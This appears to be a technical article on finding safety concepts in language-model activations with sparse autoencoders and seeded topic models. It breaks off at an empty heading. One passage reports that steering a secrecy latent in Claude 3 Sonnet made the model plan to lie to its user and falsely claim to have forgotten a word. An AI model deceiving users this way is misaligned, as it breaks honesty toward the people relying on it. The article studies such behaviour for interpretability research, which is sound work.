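# Guiding Unsupervised Feature Discovery Toward Safety Concepts While Staying Faithful to the Model

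## Why unsupervised methods can miss the concepts that matter for safety

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer until it predicts the next token. Researchers call these lists activations, and much of interpretability research is about working out what they represent. One family of methods does this without labels. A researcher collects millions of activations, an algorithm splits them into a limited set of recurring parts, and the researcher then names each part by reading the texts where it is strong.

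Such unsupervised methods suit exploration because nobody has to know in advance what the model contains. A safety analyst, however, usually starts with a target concept, such as deception or refusal (the model declining a harmful request), and wants to know whether the model represents it and whether that representation affects the model's behavior. An unsupervised method may find one part that clearly matches the concept, a few parts that each capture only a fragment of it, or nothing. Some researchers therefore guide the methods with seeds (words, examples or directions supplied in advance) or with anchors that tie a concept to one chosen part. How much guidance can help depends on why the unguided methods fail.

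### From activations to components

A model's activation for one token at one layer is a vector h of d numbers, where d is 768 in the small version of GPT-2. Individual coordinates of h, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor units of analysis. Most current methods start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction φᵢ in activation space and that h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents far more directions than it has dimensions. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, only nearly so, and this representation works as long as few of them are present at once. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons with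 several meanings can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons, and dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

A factorization approximates a matrix X, whose columns are n activations, by a product AS. The columns of A are directions (the dictionary), and each column of S holds the coefficients that rebuild one activation from them. A component is one direction together with its coefficients. In nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), no entry of A or S can be negative, and the algorithm searches for the pair with the smallest reconstruction error, ‖X − AS‖². The parts are easy to interpret because they can't cancel each other. For example, NMF splits a matrix of word counts into topics, each a list of words with positive weights. Activations contain negative numbers, so NMF needs either preprocessing, which may distort them, or a semi-nonnegative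 variant that constrains only S.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does a similar job, usually with many more directions than d. Its encoder computes coefficients z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises, on average over tokens,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖wᵢ‖,

where wᵢ is the direction of the i-th unit. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The sum on the right, an L1 penalty, pushes most coefficients to zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The factor ‖wᵢ‖ closes a loophole: without it the network could halve every coefficient, double every direction, and so cut the penalty while rebuilding exactly the same activation. A later design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. Most papers call the units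 of an SAE "features". "Latent" is the safer word, since "feature" can then keep its stronger sense of a variable that the model itself represents and uses; Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, draw the same line.

Deception and refusal appear in neither objective. A component for them forms only where it happens to lower the loss.

### Rare concepts

Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction p of tokens and contributes a vector of length a each time. If a dictionary has no direction for it, the average squared error rises by about p·a². Missing a concept that occurs once in a million tokens therefore adds a thousandth as much error as missing an equally strong one that occurs once in a thousand, so a dictionary of limited size fills up with the common ones.

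The best-known measurement of this effect comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of the time. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. They also compared how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, 100 to 200 of each, occur in the training text with whether each name had a latent. A name had an even chance of having one once its frequency reached a little under one divided by the number of live latents. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. That left some 12 million live latents, so the threshold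 was near one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

Templeton and colleagues note that a concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of others. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, would together pick out New York City. Such combinations help reconstruction but are of little use to someone searching for a single deception latent. The same failure occurs in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that purple underparts appear in too few of the bird photographs for a dedicated latent to form.

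How rare a concept is depends on the SAE's training text. The Sonnet dictionaries were trained on web pages and books, with none of the human-and-assistant dialogues that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude. Those dialogues are where a model refuses requests. Some latents still responded sensibly in dialogues, but a dictionary trained without them is less likely to capture a behaviour that occurs mainly in chat.

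### Fragments and mixtures

Even a common concept can be split across several latents, which researchers call splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, with the latents becoming narrower as the dictionary grew. Splitting is often useful, since the finer distinctions may be real. But if deception were split across eleven latents, an analyst who monitored only one would miss the cases covered by the other ten.

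Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that stays off for the token "short", because a latent specific to "short" already covers part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let g and s be orthogonal unit vectors, where g is a general direction and s is a specific one that occurs only together with g. Two separate latents reconstruct g + s with coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. One merged latent along (g + s)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with a single coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Merging therefore lowers the loss, but the general latent now stays off when s is present. Under TopK, merging frees one of the k places.

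*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two true features that always occur together. If every lie in a corpus came from the villain of a story, a component for "lying villain" would fit the data as well as one for lying and another for villains, and with fewer active latents. Features can also be lost when they share their dimensions with many others. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives, for a simplified model, that such features are recovered with shrunken coefficients and that some vanish altogether.

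How much this matters in practice depends on whether analysts can use groups of latents. On the bird photographs, small groups of latents matched the annotated attributes consistently better than the best single latent did. But the group of latents active on a concept can be unstable. Bolik and colleagues put up to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun, in 200 sequences of phrases, and compared the latents active on the noun before and after. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the shovel latents should stay active. Instead, the sets changed far more than human judgement of the concepts would suggest. In a companion experiment, the overlap between sets of latents followed the model's own similarities between words more closely than it followed human ratings, so the changes may come from how the model represents these phrases rather than from a flaw in the dictionary.

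### Many factorizations of the same data

Suppose that a concept is common and also varies independently of everything else. The data may still leave open which components to report. For any invertible matrix Q,

AS = (AQ)(Q⁻¹S),

so the directions AQ with the coefficients Q⁻¹S rebuild the data exactly as well as A and S do. A few choices of Q are harmless, because they only reorder or rescale the components. The others blend directions with one another. Reconstruction error alone fixes the space that the directions span and leaves the individual directions undetermined.

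Nonnegativity rules out many choices of Q, because AQ and Q⁻¹S cannot have negative entries, but it can still leave more than one possible set of directions. For example, the matrix M with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be factored as M times the identity matrix or as the identity matrix times M. Both factorizations are exact and nonnegative, but the first gives the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), while the second gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) gives a four-by-four matrix with the same ambiguity.

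An extra assumption can select one of the tied solutions. The classic assumption is separability, which requires each component to occur alone in at least one data point. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) traces its use to remote sensing, where many pixels show a single material and so reveal its direction. In the two-by-two example, separability selects (2, 1) and (1, 2). *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that the early uniqueness proofs also needed a certain pattern of zeros in the dictionary, and it describes a milder condition that only requires the coefficients to be sufficiently scattered. Activations seem unlikely to satisfy separability, because any token in running text carries grammar, topic and tone at once, and it is hard to imagine one that carries only deception.

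Sparsity rules out more of the alternatives in an SAE. A generic Q turns sparse coefficients into dense ones, so the penalty (or the limit k) excludes it. Multiple sparse descriptions still remain, and the merged latent for g + s shows that the sparsest need not be the true one. Classical theory guarantees recovery of the true dictionary when its directions overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

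Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, state the problem in statistical terms with an example. An observer sees u half the time and v half the time. In one account, concepts c and d each occur with probability 1/2, c always produces u, and d always produces v. In another, concept a occurs with probability 3/4 and produces u two times in three and v otherwise, while concept b occurs with probability 1/4 and always produces v. Both accounts give the same distribution of observations, so more data will not help the observer choose between them. But when she sees v, she should be certain of d under the first account and consider a and b equally likely under the second.

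Different training runs find different features, as we would expect if the objective allows several solutions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the runs shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). About 52 per cent of latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent of the other runs. Longer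 training reduced the unstable share, but it was still around 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that stability depends on k, the number of latents active at once. Across three runs on Pythia-70m, a very small open model, 64 per cent of latents were stable at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 hardly ever fired, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable. Activations in that model have only 512 dimensions, so a description that uses 256 latents is hardly sparse, which may explain why the sparsity constraint no longer favours one set of latents over another. The percentages in this section come from different models, dictionary sizes and definitions of stability, so there is no single rate of instability to quote.

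The content of the unstable latents matters more than their number. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents span roughly the same low-dimensional subspace in every run, as if each run had applied its own Q within a shared region. They reproduced the effect with artificial data, where nearly every run recovered the 80 generic directions, but 20 directions confined to a plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly tracked surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. Instability alone is therefore weak evidence that a run has missed anything important. But unstable latents fired on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so a rare safety concept could well be among them.

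### The safety latents of Claude 3 Sonnet, and what followed

Among the millions of latents in the Sonnet study, Templeton and colleagues also identified some for security holes in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, treacherous turns, scam emails and the development of biological weapons, a finding that drew wide attention. They found these latents mostly by writing prompts about a concept, often adding contrasting prompts without it, and keeping the latents that were active on the first set and inactive on the second. They thus used human knowledge of the target concept after training, to filter a dictionary that had formed without it.

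Several of these latents also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, the model claimed to have forgotten a word, which it cannot do. When the researchers held a latent for internal conflict at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget.

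Templeton and colleagues write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". A model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying, so a latent that fires on stories of betrayal may reflect only that knowledge. The steering results are open to a similar doubt, because setting a latent to five times its maximum puts the model in a state that it may never reach by itself. Each dictionary also left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and that part could contain a target concept that the dictionary missed.

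Since that work in May 2024, researchers have replaced the L1 penalty with learned thresholds and with TopK, and published ready-made dictionaries for the open Gemma and Llama models. They have also built transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a computation instead of reconstructing a state. According to Barez and colleagues, better sparsity and reconstruction scores have not reliably improved results on practical tasks.

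Later comparisons with simpler methods have also been less favourable to SAEs. Templeton and colleagues tried difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. Using only a handful of examples, they got directions that they could not interpret and that mostly failed to steer the model, but they warned against generalising from so few. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, cites a later benchmark that steers a Llama model towards a chosen output language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents, though the two tests used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable for a concept known in advance.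 However, such a method returns a direction for whatever labels it receives, whether or not the model has a corresponding variable.

### Three senses of "faithful"

People call a component faithful to a model for three different reasons. It may belong to a factorization with low reconstruction error, which measures fit to the activations as data. It may detect the target concept, with a high coefficient when the concept is present and a low one when it is absent, which measures agreement with somebody's labels. Or it may correspond to a variable that the model computes and then uses. Only the third is faithfulness in the strict sense, and an analyst needs it to say that the model refused because of this component. Good reconstruction and good detection together do not establish it.

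Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which an activation has three coordinates and the rest of the model computes its output as h₂ + h₃. An input with the target concept gives the activation (2, 0, 1), and an input without it gives (0, 0, 0). A dictionary with one direction along the first coordinate and another along the third reconstructs both activations exactly. The first direction detects the concept perfectly, with a coefficient of 2 on one input and 0 on the other. But the model does not use the first coordinate, so setting it to zero leaves the output at 1. If the dictionary could keep only one of the two directions, minimizing reconstruction error would select the first, which preserves four fifths of the squared length of (2, 0, 1) but loses the whole difference in output between the two inputs.

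Testing whether the model uses a direction therefore means changing the activation and watching the output, but the example shows that this test can mislead too. Suppose we copy the part of the activation that lies along (1, 1, 0) from the input with the concept to the input without it. The activation (0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, as if the direction carried the concept. But the third coordinate, through which the model normally produces the difference, has not changed. The signal came from the first coordinate, which the model ignores, and affected the output through the second, which is inactive on both inputs.

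## Seeds, anchors and constraints in topic models

When several factorizations fit the data equally well, an analyst can favor one without increasing reconstruction error. Topic-modeling researchers have been developing ways to do this since about 2009, and recent attempts to do the same with language models draw on their methods. In a topic model's data matrix X, each column is a document, each row is a word, and each entry records how often that word occurs in that document, often with less weight for words that are common across documents. In the factorization X ≈ AS, each column of A is a topic, a component made of nonnegative weights on words, and each column of S records how much of each topic one document contains.

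Supervision can be applied to either factor of the product AS, and the choice affects which factorization is favoured. The earlier matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) can also be read as the counts of two words in two documents. One of its exact factorizations makes each document its own topic, and another makes each word its own topic, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Labelling the first document as the only member of a class favours the first factorization, because it has a topic that occurs only in that document. Supplying word one as a seed favours the second, because it has a topic containing only word one.

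### Labels on documents

Semi-supervised NMF adds labels on documents. Haddock, Kassab and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised NMF Models for Topic Modeling in Learning Tasks*, study several versions of it, of which the basic one minimises

‖X − AS‖² + λ‖Y − BS‖²

over nonnegative A, B and S. Y has a row for each class and a column for each document, with a 1 where the document belongs to the class. B has a row for each class and a column for each topic, and it shows which classes each topic goes with. The coefficients S appear in both terms, so the topic amounts that rebuild a document's words must also predict its class. The number λ sets how much a wrong label costs compared with a wrong word count. For documents without a label, a mask of zeros removes the second term, so a few labelled documents can guide the factorization of many.

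Haddock and colleagues point out that stacking Y underneath X, and B underneath A, turns the whole problem into a single NMF. A label then acts like an extra word that occurs in every document of its class. They also show that if counts and labels both equal the model's values plus Gaussian noise, the most likely factorization is the one found with λ set to the noise variance of the counts divided by that of the labels. Choosing a large λ therefore assumes that the labels are much less noisy than the counts.

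They tested the method on 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups, using 13 topics and five broad classes that covered 13 newsgroups. After training, they held A and B fixed, computed each test message's topic amounts from its words alone, and predicted the class with the largest entry in BS. Plain NMF followed by a separate classifier got 71.0 per cent right, while semi-supervised NMF got between 79.4 and 81.9 per cent, depending on the error measure. Two ordinary classifiers working directly on a vocabulary of 5,000 words got 80.7 and 82.3 per cent, so semi-supervised NMF's 13 topic amounts per message predicted the class nearly as well as the full text.

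They were worse at distinctions that the labels did not cover. In the run that Haddock and colleagues examined, only one topic belonged to the class Computers, which contains separate newsgroups for graphics, Mac hardware and windowing software. One topic is enough to predict that class, so the label term does nothing to separate the three newsgroups.

### Seed words in the dictionary

Often an analyst has no labelled documents but can list a few relevant words. Vendrow, Haddock and colleagues (2020), in *On a Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, introduced Guided NMF for this case. It minimises

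‖X − AS‖² + λ‖Y − AB‖.

Here Y has a row for each word and a column for each list of seeds, with a 1 for every word on the list. B has a row for each topic and a column for each list. The second term is small when the topics in A can rebuild the seed lists. Nobody assigns the lists to topics in advance. After fitting, the largest entry in a column of B identifies the topic that formed around that list, and the topic's row of S ranks the documents by how much of the topic they contain.

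The seed term has an odd effect when we look at it alone. Suppose that a single topic accounts for a one-word seed. Let a be the topic's vector of word weights and a₁ its weight on the seed word. The best possible entry of B then leaves a squared error of

1 − a₁²/‖a‖².

In the example with two words, the topic (2, 1) leaves an error of 1/5 and the topic (1, 0) leaves none, so any positive λ is enough to select the factorization with (1, 0). A topic with equal weight on the seed and three other words leaves an error of 3/4. The error is zero only when the topic consists of the seed word alone. Related words must therefore come from the reconstruction term, which favours grouping words that occur in the same documents. If λ is too high, the topic shrinks to the seed word.

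Vendrow and colleagues give the seed term without a square, while later work squares it. With the square, the objective is exactly that of plain NMF on X with the extra columns √λ·Y appended. Each seed is then an artificial document that contains only the seed words and has more weight as λ grows.

In one test, Vendrow and colleagues used tweets by candidates in the 2016 US election. Plain NMF with eight topics returned mostly candidates and slogans. For example, one topic had the top words "tedcruz", "cruz" and "cruzcrew", and another had "kasich", "john" and "johnkasich". They then seeded "economy" and "obamacare", again with eight topics. One topic now had the top words "economy", "jobs", "tax", "plan" and "create", and another had "obamacare", "fullrepeal", "repeal", "replace" and "fight". The analyst supplied only the two seed words, so the other words add information. They show that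 these tweets mentioned the health-care law mainly as something to repeal.

The other six topics still mostly concerned candidates, but the topic of Donald Trump's slogans was gone, and its former top word, "thank", had moved to Ted Cruz's topic. Because the number of topics is fixed, each seeded topic leaves one fewer to cover the rest of the data, which is then divided differently.

The second test used 1,000 messages from ten newsgroups, with four topics and the seeds "pitch", "medical" and "space". The "space" topic looks right, with "nasa", "shuttle", "launch" and "orbit". The "pitch" topic contains "curveball" and "giants" but also "stiffness", "loosen", "shoulder" and "rotation", so it seems closer to a discussion of one pitcher's sore arm than to baseball in general. In another run, the "religion" topic included "compulsion" and "gunpoint". Vendrow and colleagues describe all these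 topics as clear. But a single seed word can attract only the words it occurs with, and with 100 messages per newsgroup, those may come from a handful of posts.

### Labels and seeds together

Li, Tseng and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Semi-Supervised Non-negative Matrix Factorization on Legal Documents*, put both kinds of supervision into one objective. In the notation used so far, it is

‖X − AS‖² + λ‖Y − AB‖² + μ‖L ⊙ (Z − CS)‖².

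Y holds the seeds, Z holds the document labels, and C relates classes to topics. L masks missing labels, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Setting μ to zero gives Guided NMF, and setting λ to zero gives semi-supervised NMF.

No formula gives the minimum directly. The algorithm starts from random nonnegative matrices and updates one at a time while holding the others fixed:

A ← A ⊙ (XSᵀ + λYBᵀ) / (ASSᵀ + λABBᵀ)

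S ← S ⊙ (AᵀX + μCᵀ(L ⊙ Z)) / (AᵀAS + μCᵀ(L ⊙ CS))

B ← B ⊙ (AᵀY) / (AᵀAB)

C ← C ⊙ ((L ⊙ Z)Sᵀ) / ((L ⊙ CS)Sᵀ)

The divisions are also entry by entry. Each rule is a gradient descent step, sized so that no entry becomes negative. An entry grows when its numerator exceeds its denominator and stops changing when the two are equal. The seeds Y appear in the updates for A and B, and the labels Z in those for S and C. Seeds therefore affect the coefficients S only through A, and labels affect the dictionary A only through S.

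To see what a seed does in one step, suppose that a topic gives "economy" and "jobs" a weight of 0.2 each, and that for both words the data contribute 2 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator. Without a seed, neither weight changes. If we then seed "economy" with λ = 10, and the seed's entry in B is 1 for this topic and 0 for the others, the numerator for "economy" becomes 2 + 10 = 12 and the denominator 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4, so its weight triples to 0.6. For "jobs", the numerator stays at 2 while the denominator becomes 4, so its weight halves to 0.1. In later rounds, documents that mention both words raise the weight of "jobs" again.

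Li and colleagues tried the model on 203 appeal briefs from the California Innocence Project, a legal nonprofit that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. Each brief had one or more of 13 crime labels, and the seeds were the names of the crimes. They hid the labels of 30 per cent of the briefs and predicted them. Semi-supervised NMF without seeds tended to label every brief "murder", the most common crime in the set. With seeds, the model also assigned the rarer labels, and the average F1 score across crimes improved. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) About a dozen seed words therefore helped with the rarity problem, even though the model already had labels for the other briefs.

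The size of the improvement is harder to trust. For each setting of μ, Li and colleagues tried eight values of λ, scored them on the hidden labels and reported the best. They also gave both models the number of labels on each hidden brief. The paper also reports that labels make seeded topics more coherent, meaning roughly that a topic's top words occur in the same documents. With seven topics, the best average coherence was 1,181 for the combined model and 1,169 for Guided NMF, a difference of about 1 per cent. These coherence results deserve little weight, because the printed formula cannot give scores much above 300 for topics of 30 keywords, and the results for six topics and for nine are identical to the last digit.

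### Seeds as prior probabilities

A different family of methods starts from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a probabilistic model in which every document is a mixture of topics and every topic is a probability distribution over words. *Incorporating Prior Lexical Information in Topic Models* (Jagarlamudi, Udupa and Daumé, 2016) describes Seeded LDA, which gives each topic two distributions, one over the whole vocabulary and one over only the seed words. To produce a word, the model picks a topic from the document's mixture, then flips a biased coin to choose which of that topic's two distributions to draw the word from.

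Seeds bring related words into their topic because those words appear in the same documents. An article that mentions "wheat" and "corn" already contains much of the grain topic, so the model fits better if that topic also includes "tonnes" than if a second topic has to account for the word. The constraint is soft because any word may still enter any topic through the ordinary distribution.

Jagarlamudi and colleagues tested the model on the five largest categories of a Reuters news collection, which range from 2,709 articles on earnings to 351 on crude oil. They expected unguided LDA to concentrate on the largest category, because that raises the likelihood most. Seeds helped only a little. An F-measure of how well the topics matched the categories rose from 0.658 to 0.685. The Rand index, the share of document pairs that the topics group or separate as the categories do, rose from 0.805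 to 0.813.

Vendrow and colleagues compared Guided NMF with Seeded LDA on the ten newsgroups. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a random message from the target class scores higher on the seeded topic than a random message from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For the space class they report:

| Number of topics | Method | 1 seed word | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Guided NMF | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
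| 4 | Seeded LDA | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 10 | Guided NMF | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | Seeded LDA | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the paper's reported scores, Guided NMF is much better with one seed word and Seeded LDA is somewhat better with many topics and at least two seed words, but the Seeded LDA scores almost certainly contain a copying error. All twelve are the same, to two decimals, for the space and baseball classes, while the Guided NMF scores differ, so a reader cannot tell which class the Seeded LDA scores belong to. A score of 0.31 is also suspicious because it is well below chance, as if the seeded topic had formed around something else and the space messages had gone to other topics.

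The choice of seeds may also have favoured Guided NMF, because Vendrow and colleagues took them from words that often appeared in NMF's space and baseball topics. They give no AUC for plain NMF, and they note that the desired topics are more likely to form without help when there are more topics, so it is unclear how much the seeds contributed at ten topics. The table does support the claim that Guided NMF depends little on the number of seed words, since its scores for the space class stay between 0.83 and 0.89 throughout.

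*Seeded Poisson Factorization* (Prostmaier, Vávra and colleagues, 2025) treats seeds as soft preferences with an explicit strength. It models each word count as a random draw whose average is the sum, over topics, of the topic's amount in the document times the word's weight in the topic. Before fitting, the expected weight is 1 for an ordinary word. A seed word gets an additional part with an expected weight of about 3.3, for a total of roughly 4.3. Fitting can lower this weight if the documents do not support it. On Amazon reviews, with seeds describing the product categories, Prostmaier and colleagues report that the model classified better than two guided versions of LDA and still worked with imperfect seeds.

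### Links and anchor words

A must-link constraint makes two words more likely to share a topic, and a cannot-link constraint makes them less likely to. Gallagher, Reing and colleagues (2016) note in *Anchored Correlation Explanation* that such links separate muddled topics but are a less direct way to make a topic form around a chosen word. For instance, a must-link between "drought" and "famine" doesn't determine which topic the two words share or whether that topic is about drought. Z-labels are a harder constraint that restricts a word to a given set of topics. They are useful for a word with two meanings, but the user has to know in advance which topics the meanings belong to.

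Arora and colleagues (2012) used "anchor word" in a stricter sense than a word chosen by a user, to mean a word that occurs in only one topic. This applies the separability assumption from remote sensing to words instead of pixels. If "curveball" occurs only in the baseball topic, then every document containing it is partly about baseball, and the words that accompany it show what else the topic contains. Their algorithm finds such words automatically. Calling a word an anchor in this sense makes a claim about the text collection, and that claim can be false. Later versions let users add anchors by hand, as instructions to the algorithm rather than claims about the text.

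### Anchored CorEx

Gallagher and colleagues take the second approach with a method that does not rebuild word counts at all. Correlation Explanation (CorEx) records only whether each word occurs in each document, and it looks for topics, themselves either present or absent, that explain why words occur together. It measures the dependence among a group of words by their total correlation,

TC(X) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X),

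where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about whether a word occurs (or, for H(X), about which combination of words occurs). Total correlation is zero exactly when the words are independent. Suppose that two words each occur in half of the documents, always together. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, so the total correlation is 1 bit. A topic that is present in exactly those documents explains all of it, because once we know the topic, nothing about either word remains uncertain.

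With several topics Yⱼ, CorEx maximises

Σⱼ [ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ I(Xᵢ : Yⱼ) − I(X : Yⱼ) ],

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The weight αᵢⱼ goes to 1 for the topic most informative about word i and towards 0 for the others. Each word therefore ends up in one topic.

This objective closely resembles the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data X into a summary Y that keeps information about another variable Z. The bottleneck maximises β·I(Z : Y) − I(X : Y), where β sets the weight given to information about Z relative to compression. In CorEx, the words take the place of Z. An analyst who cares about word i can therefore anchor it to topic j by replacing the learned weight αᵢⱼ with a fixed number βᵢⱼ of at least 1. When the algorithm estimates whether a document contains the topic, it multiplies the evidence from each word by that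 word's weight. An anchor with β = 5 counts as much as five ordinary words that are equally informative. The algorithm still learns from the data which other words belong to the topic.

Gallagher and colleagues evaluated this on 18,943 news articles on disaster relief, labelled with 21 types of disaster, and 1,237 hospital discharge summaries, labelled with 15 conditions often associated with obesity. For each label, they used as anchors the five words that had the highest mutual information with it, rather than words chosen by experts. The experiments therefore show what good anchors can do when somebody already has the labels.

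In a first experiment, they anchored the words for all disaster types at once, with β = 2, and did the same for the classes of 20 Newsgroups. Clustering documents by the anchored topics matched the labels better than clustering them by topics from CorEx without anchors, and the two sets of topics were about equally coherent. On the disaster articles, the anchored topics were less coherent than those from z-labels or from must-links and cannot-links.

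The second experiment anchored one label at a time to one topic, out of 50 topics for the disaster articles and 30 for the clinical notes. Gallagher and colleagues compared each run with an unanchored run from the same random start, and repeated this 30 times. The anchored topics were mostly more coherent, sometimes by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Labels that the unanchored topics had represented poorly gained the most, and common labels gained little. Classification improved less consistently. F1 on the clinical notes rose by about 0.1 on average and by up to 0.3 for some diseases, but on the disaster articles it rose for some labels and was consistently worse for others.

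One of the reported gains is partly circular. To check whether relevant words had entered the topics, the researchers counted how many of the ten words most informative about a label appeared among the topics' top words. The count rose by about two for many disaster types and by up to four for the diseases. But five of those ten words were the anchors, which alone may account for the rise.

All of these measures concern the label being anchored and leave open what happened to the other topics. An earlier paper on the same method gives a telling case. Reing, Kale and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation*, wanted separate topics for obesity and for obstructive sleep apnea, a breathing disorder for which obesity is a major risk factor. They judged each topic by how well it identified patients with the condition:

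| Anchors | AUC for obesity | AUC for sleep apnea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.686 |
| The name of each disease | 0.762 | 0.546 |
| The same, plus "sleep apnea" as a second anchor for that topic | 0.757 | 0.826 |

When each disease had its own name as an anchor, the obesity topic improved but also took in the term "sleep apnea". Because each word could belong to only one topic, the sleep apnea topic lost that term and was left with generic words such as "drug" and "allergy", which made it worse than with no anchors. Adding one more anchor repaired the sleep apnea topic. Reing and colleagues noticed the damage because they looked at both topics, but an analyst interested only in obesity would have seen just the improvement.

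A badly chosen anchor can also damage its own topic. On the Christianity newsgroup, Reing and colleagues found that anchoring "Jesus" lowered the F1 score from 0.45 to 0.42, while anchoring "Jesus" and "Christian" together raised it to 0.55. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier trained on the labels, reached 0.75.

Gallagher and colleagues also used anchors to divide one subject into several topics. In 869,091 tweets about the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot Michael Brown, they anchored "protest" to five topics and "riot" to five others. Some of the topics are easy to recognise, such as a "riot" topic about looted and burning stores and another about tear gas and rubber bullets, but one "protest" topic contains the words "paddy", "wagon", "beverly", "hills" and "walmart". The method returned five topics for each word because the researchers had asked for five.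 It does not test whether the tweets contain five distinct ways of talking about a protest.

### What the scores measure

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from coherence and classification scores. Coherence measures how often a topic's top words occur in the same documents. Classification measures how well the amount of each topic in a document predicts labels that people assigned, and clustering scores are a variant of this. Both measures make sense for an analyst sorting documents. For example, a relief coordinator looking for articles on drought needs a topic that ranks those articles first, but has no reason to care how it does so.

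A topic can get a high score of this kind from terms that may not predict the label in other collections, as the anchors in the disaster experiment show. The five terms most informative about the drought label were "drought", "taliban", "wheat", "refugees" and "severe drought", presumably because many of the drought reports came from Afghanistan. For reflux disease, the list included "no known drug allergy". These terms predict the labels in their own collections, so a topic that contains them scores well. The drought topic would do worse on reports of a drought in Kenya, but testing on documents from the same archive cannot show that.

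The scores also don't separate what the data contributed from what the analyst did. If someone put "wheat" and "hockey" on one seed list and made λ large enough, Guided NMF would return a topic with both words. Comparing its reconstruction error with that of the best plain factorization with the same number of topics, which is always at least as low, would show how much the seed worsened the fit. An increase near zero means that the seed only chose between factorizations that fit the data about equally well, while a large increase means that the analyst imposed the topic. Vendrow and colleagues report keywords and AUC but not this difference.

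Even a guided topic that didn't worsen the model's fit at all would only describe word counts. Many people wrote the documents, and nobody can remove the drought topic from a writer's thinking to see how the article would have turned out. This hardly matters for a topic model, because the analyst only wants to sort finished documents. But a language model's activations are an intermediate step in computing an answer, and a component can be coherent and predict its label perfectly without affecting that answer.

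## Applying seeded factorization to a language model's activations

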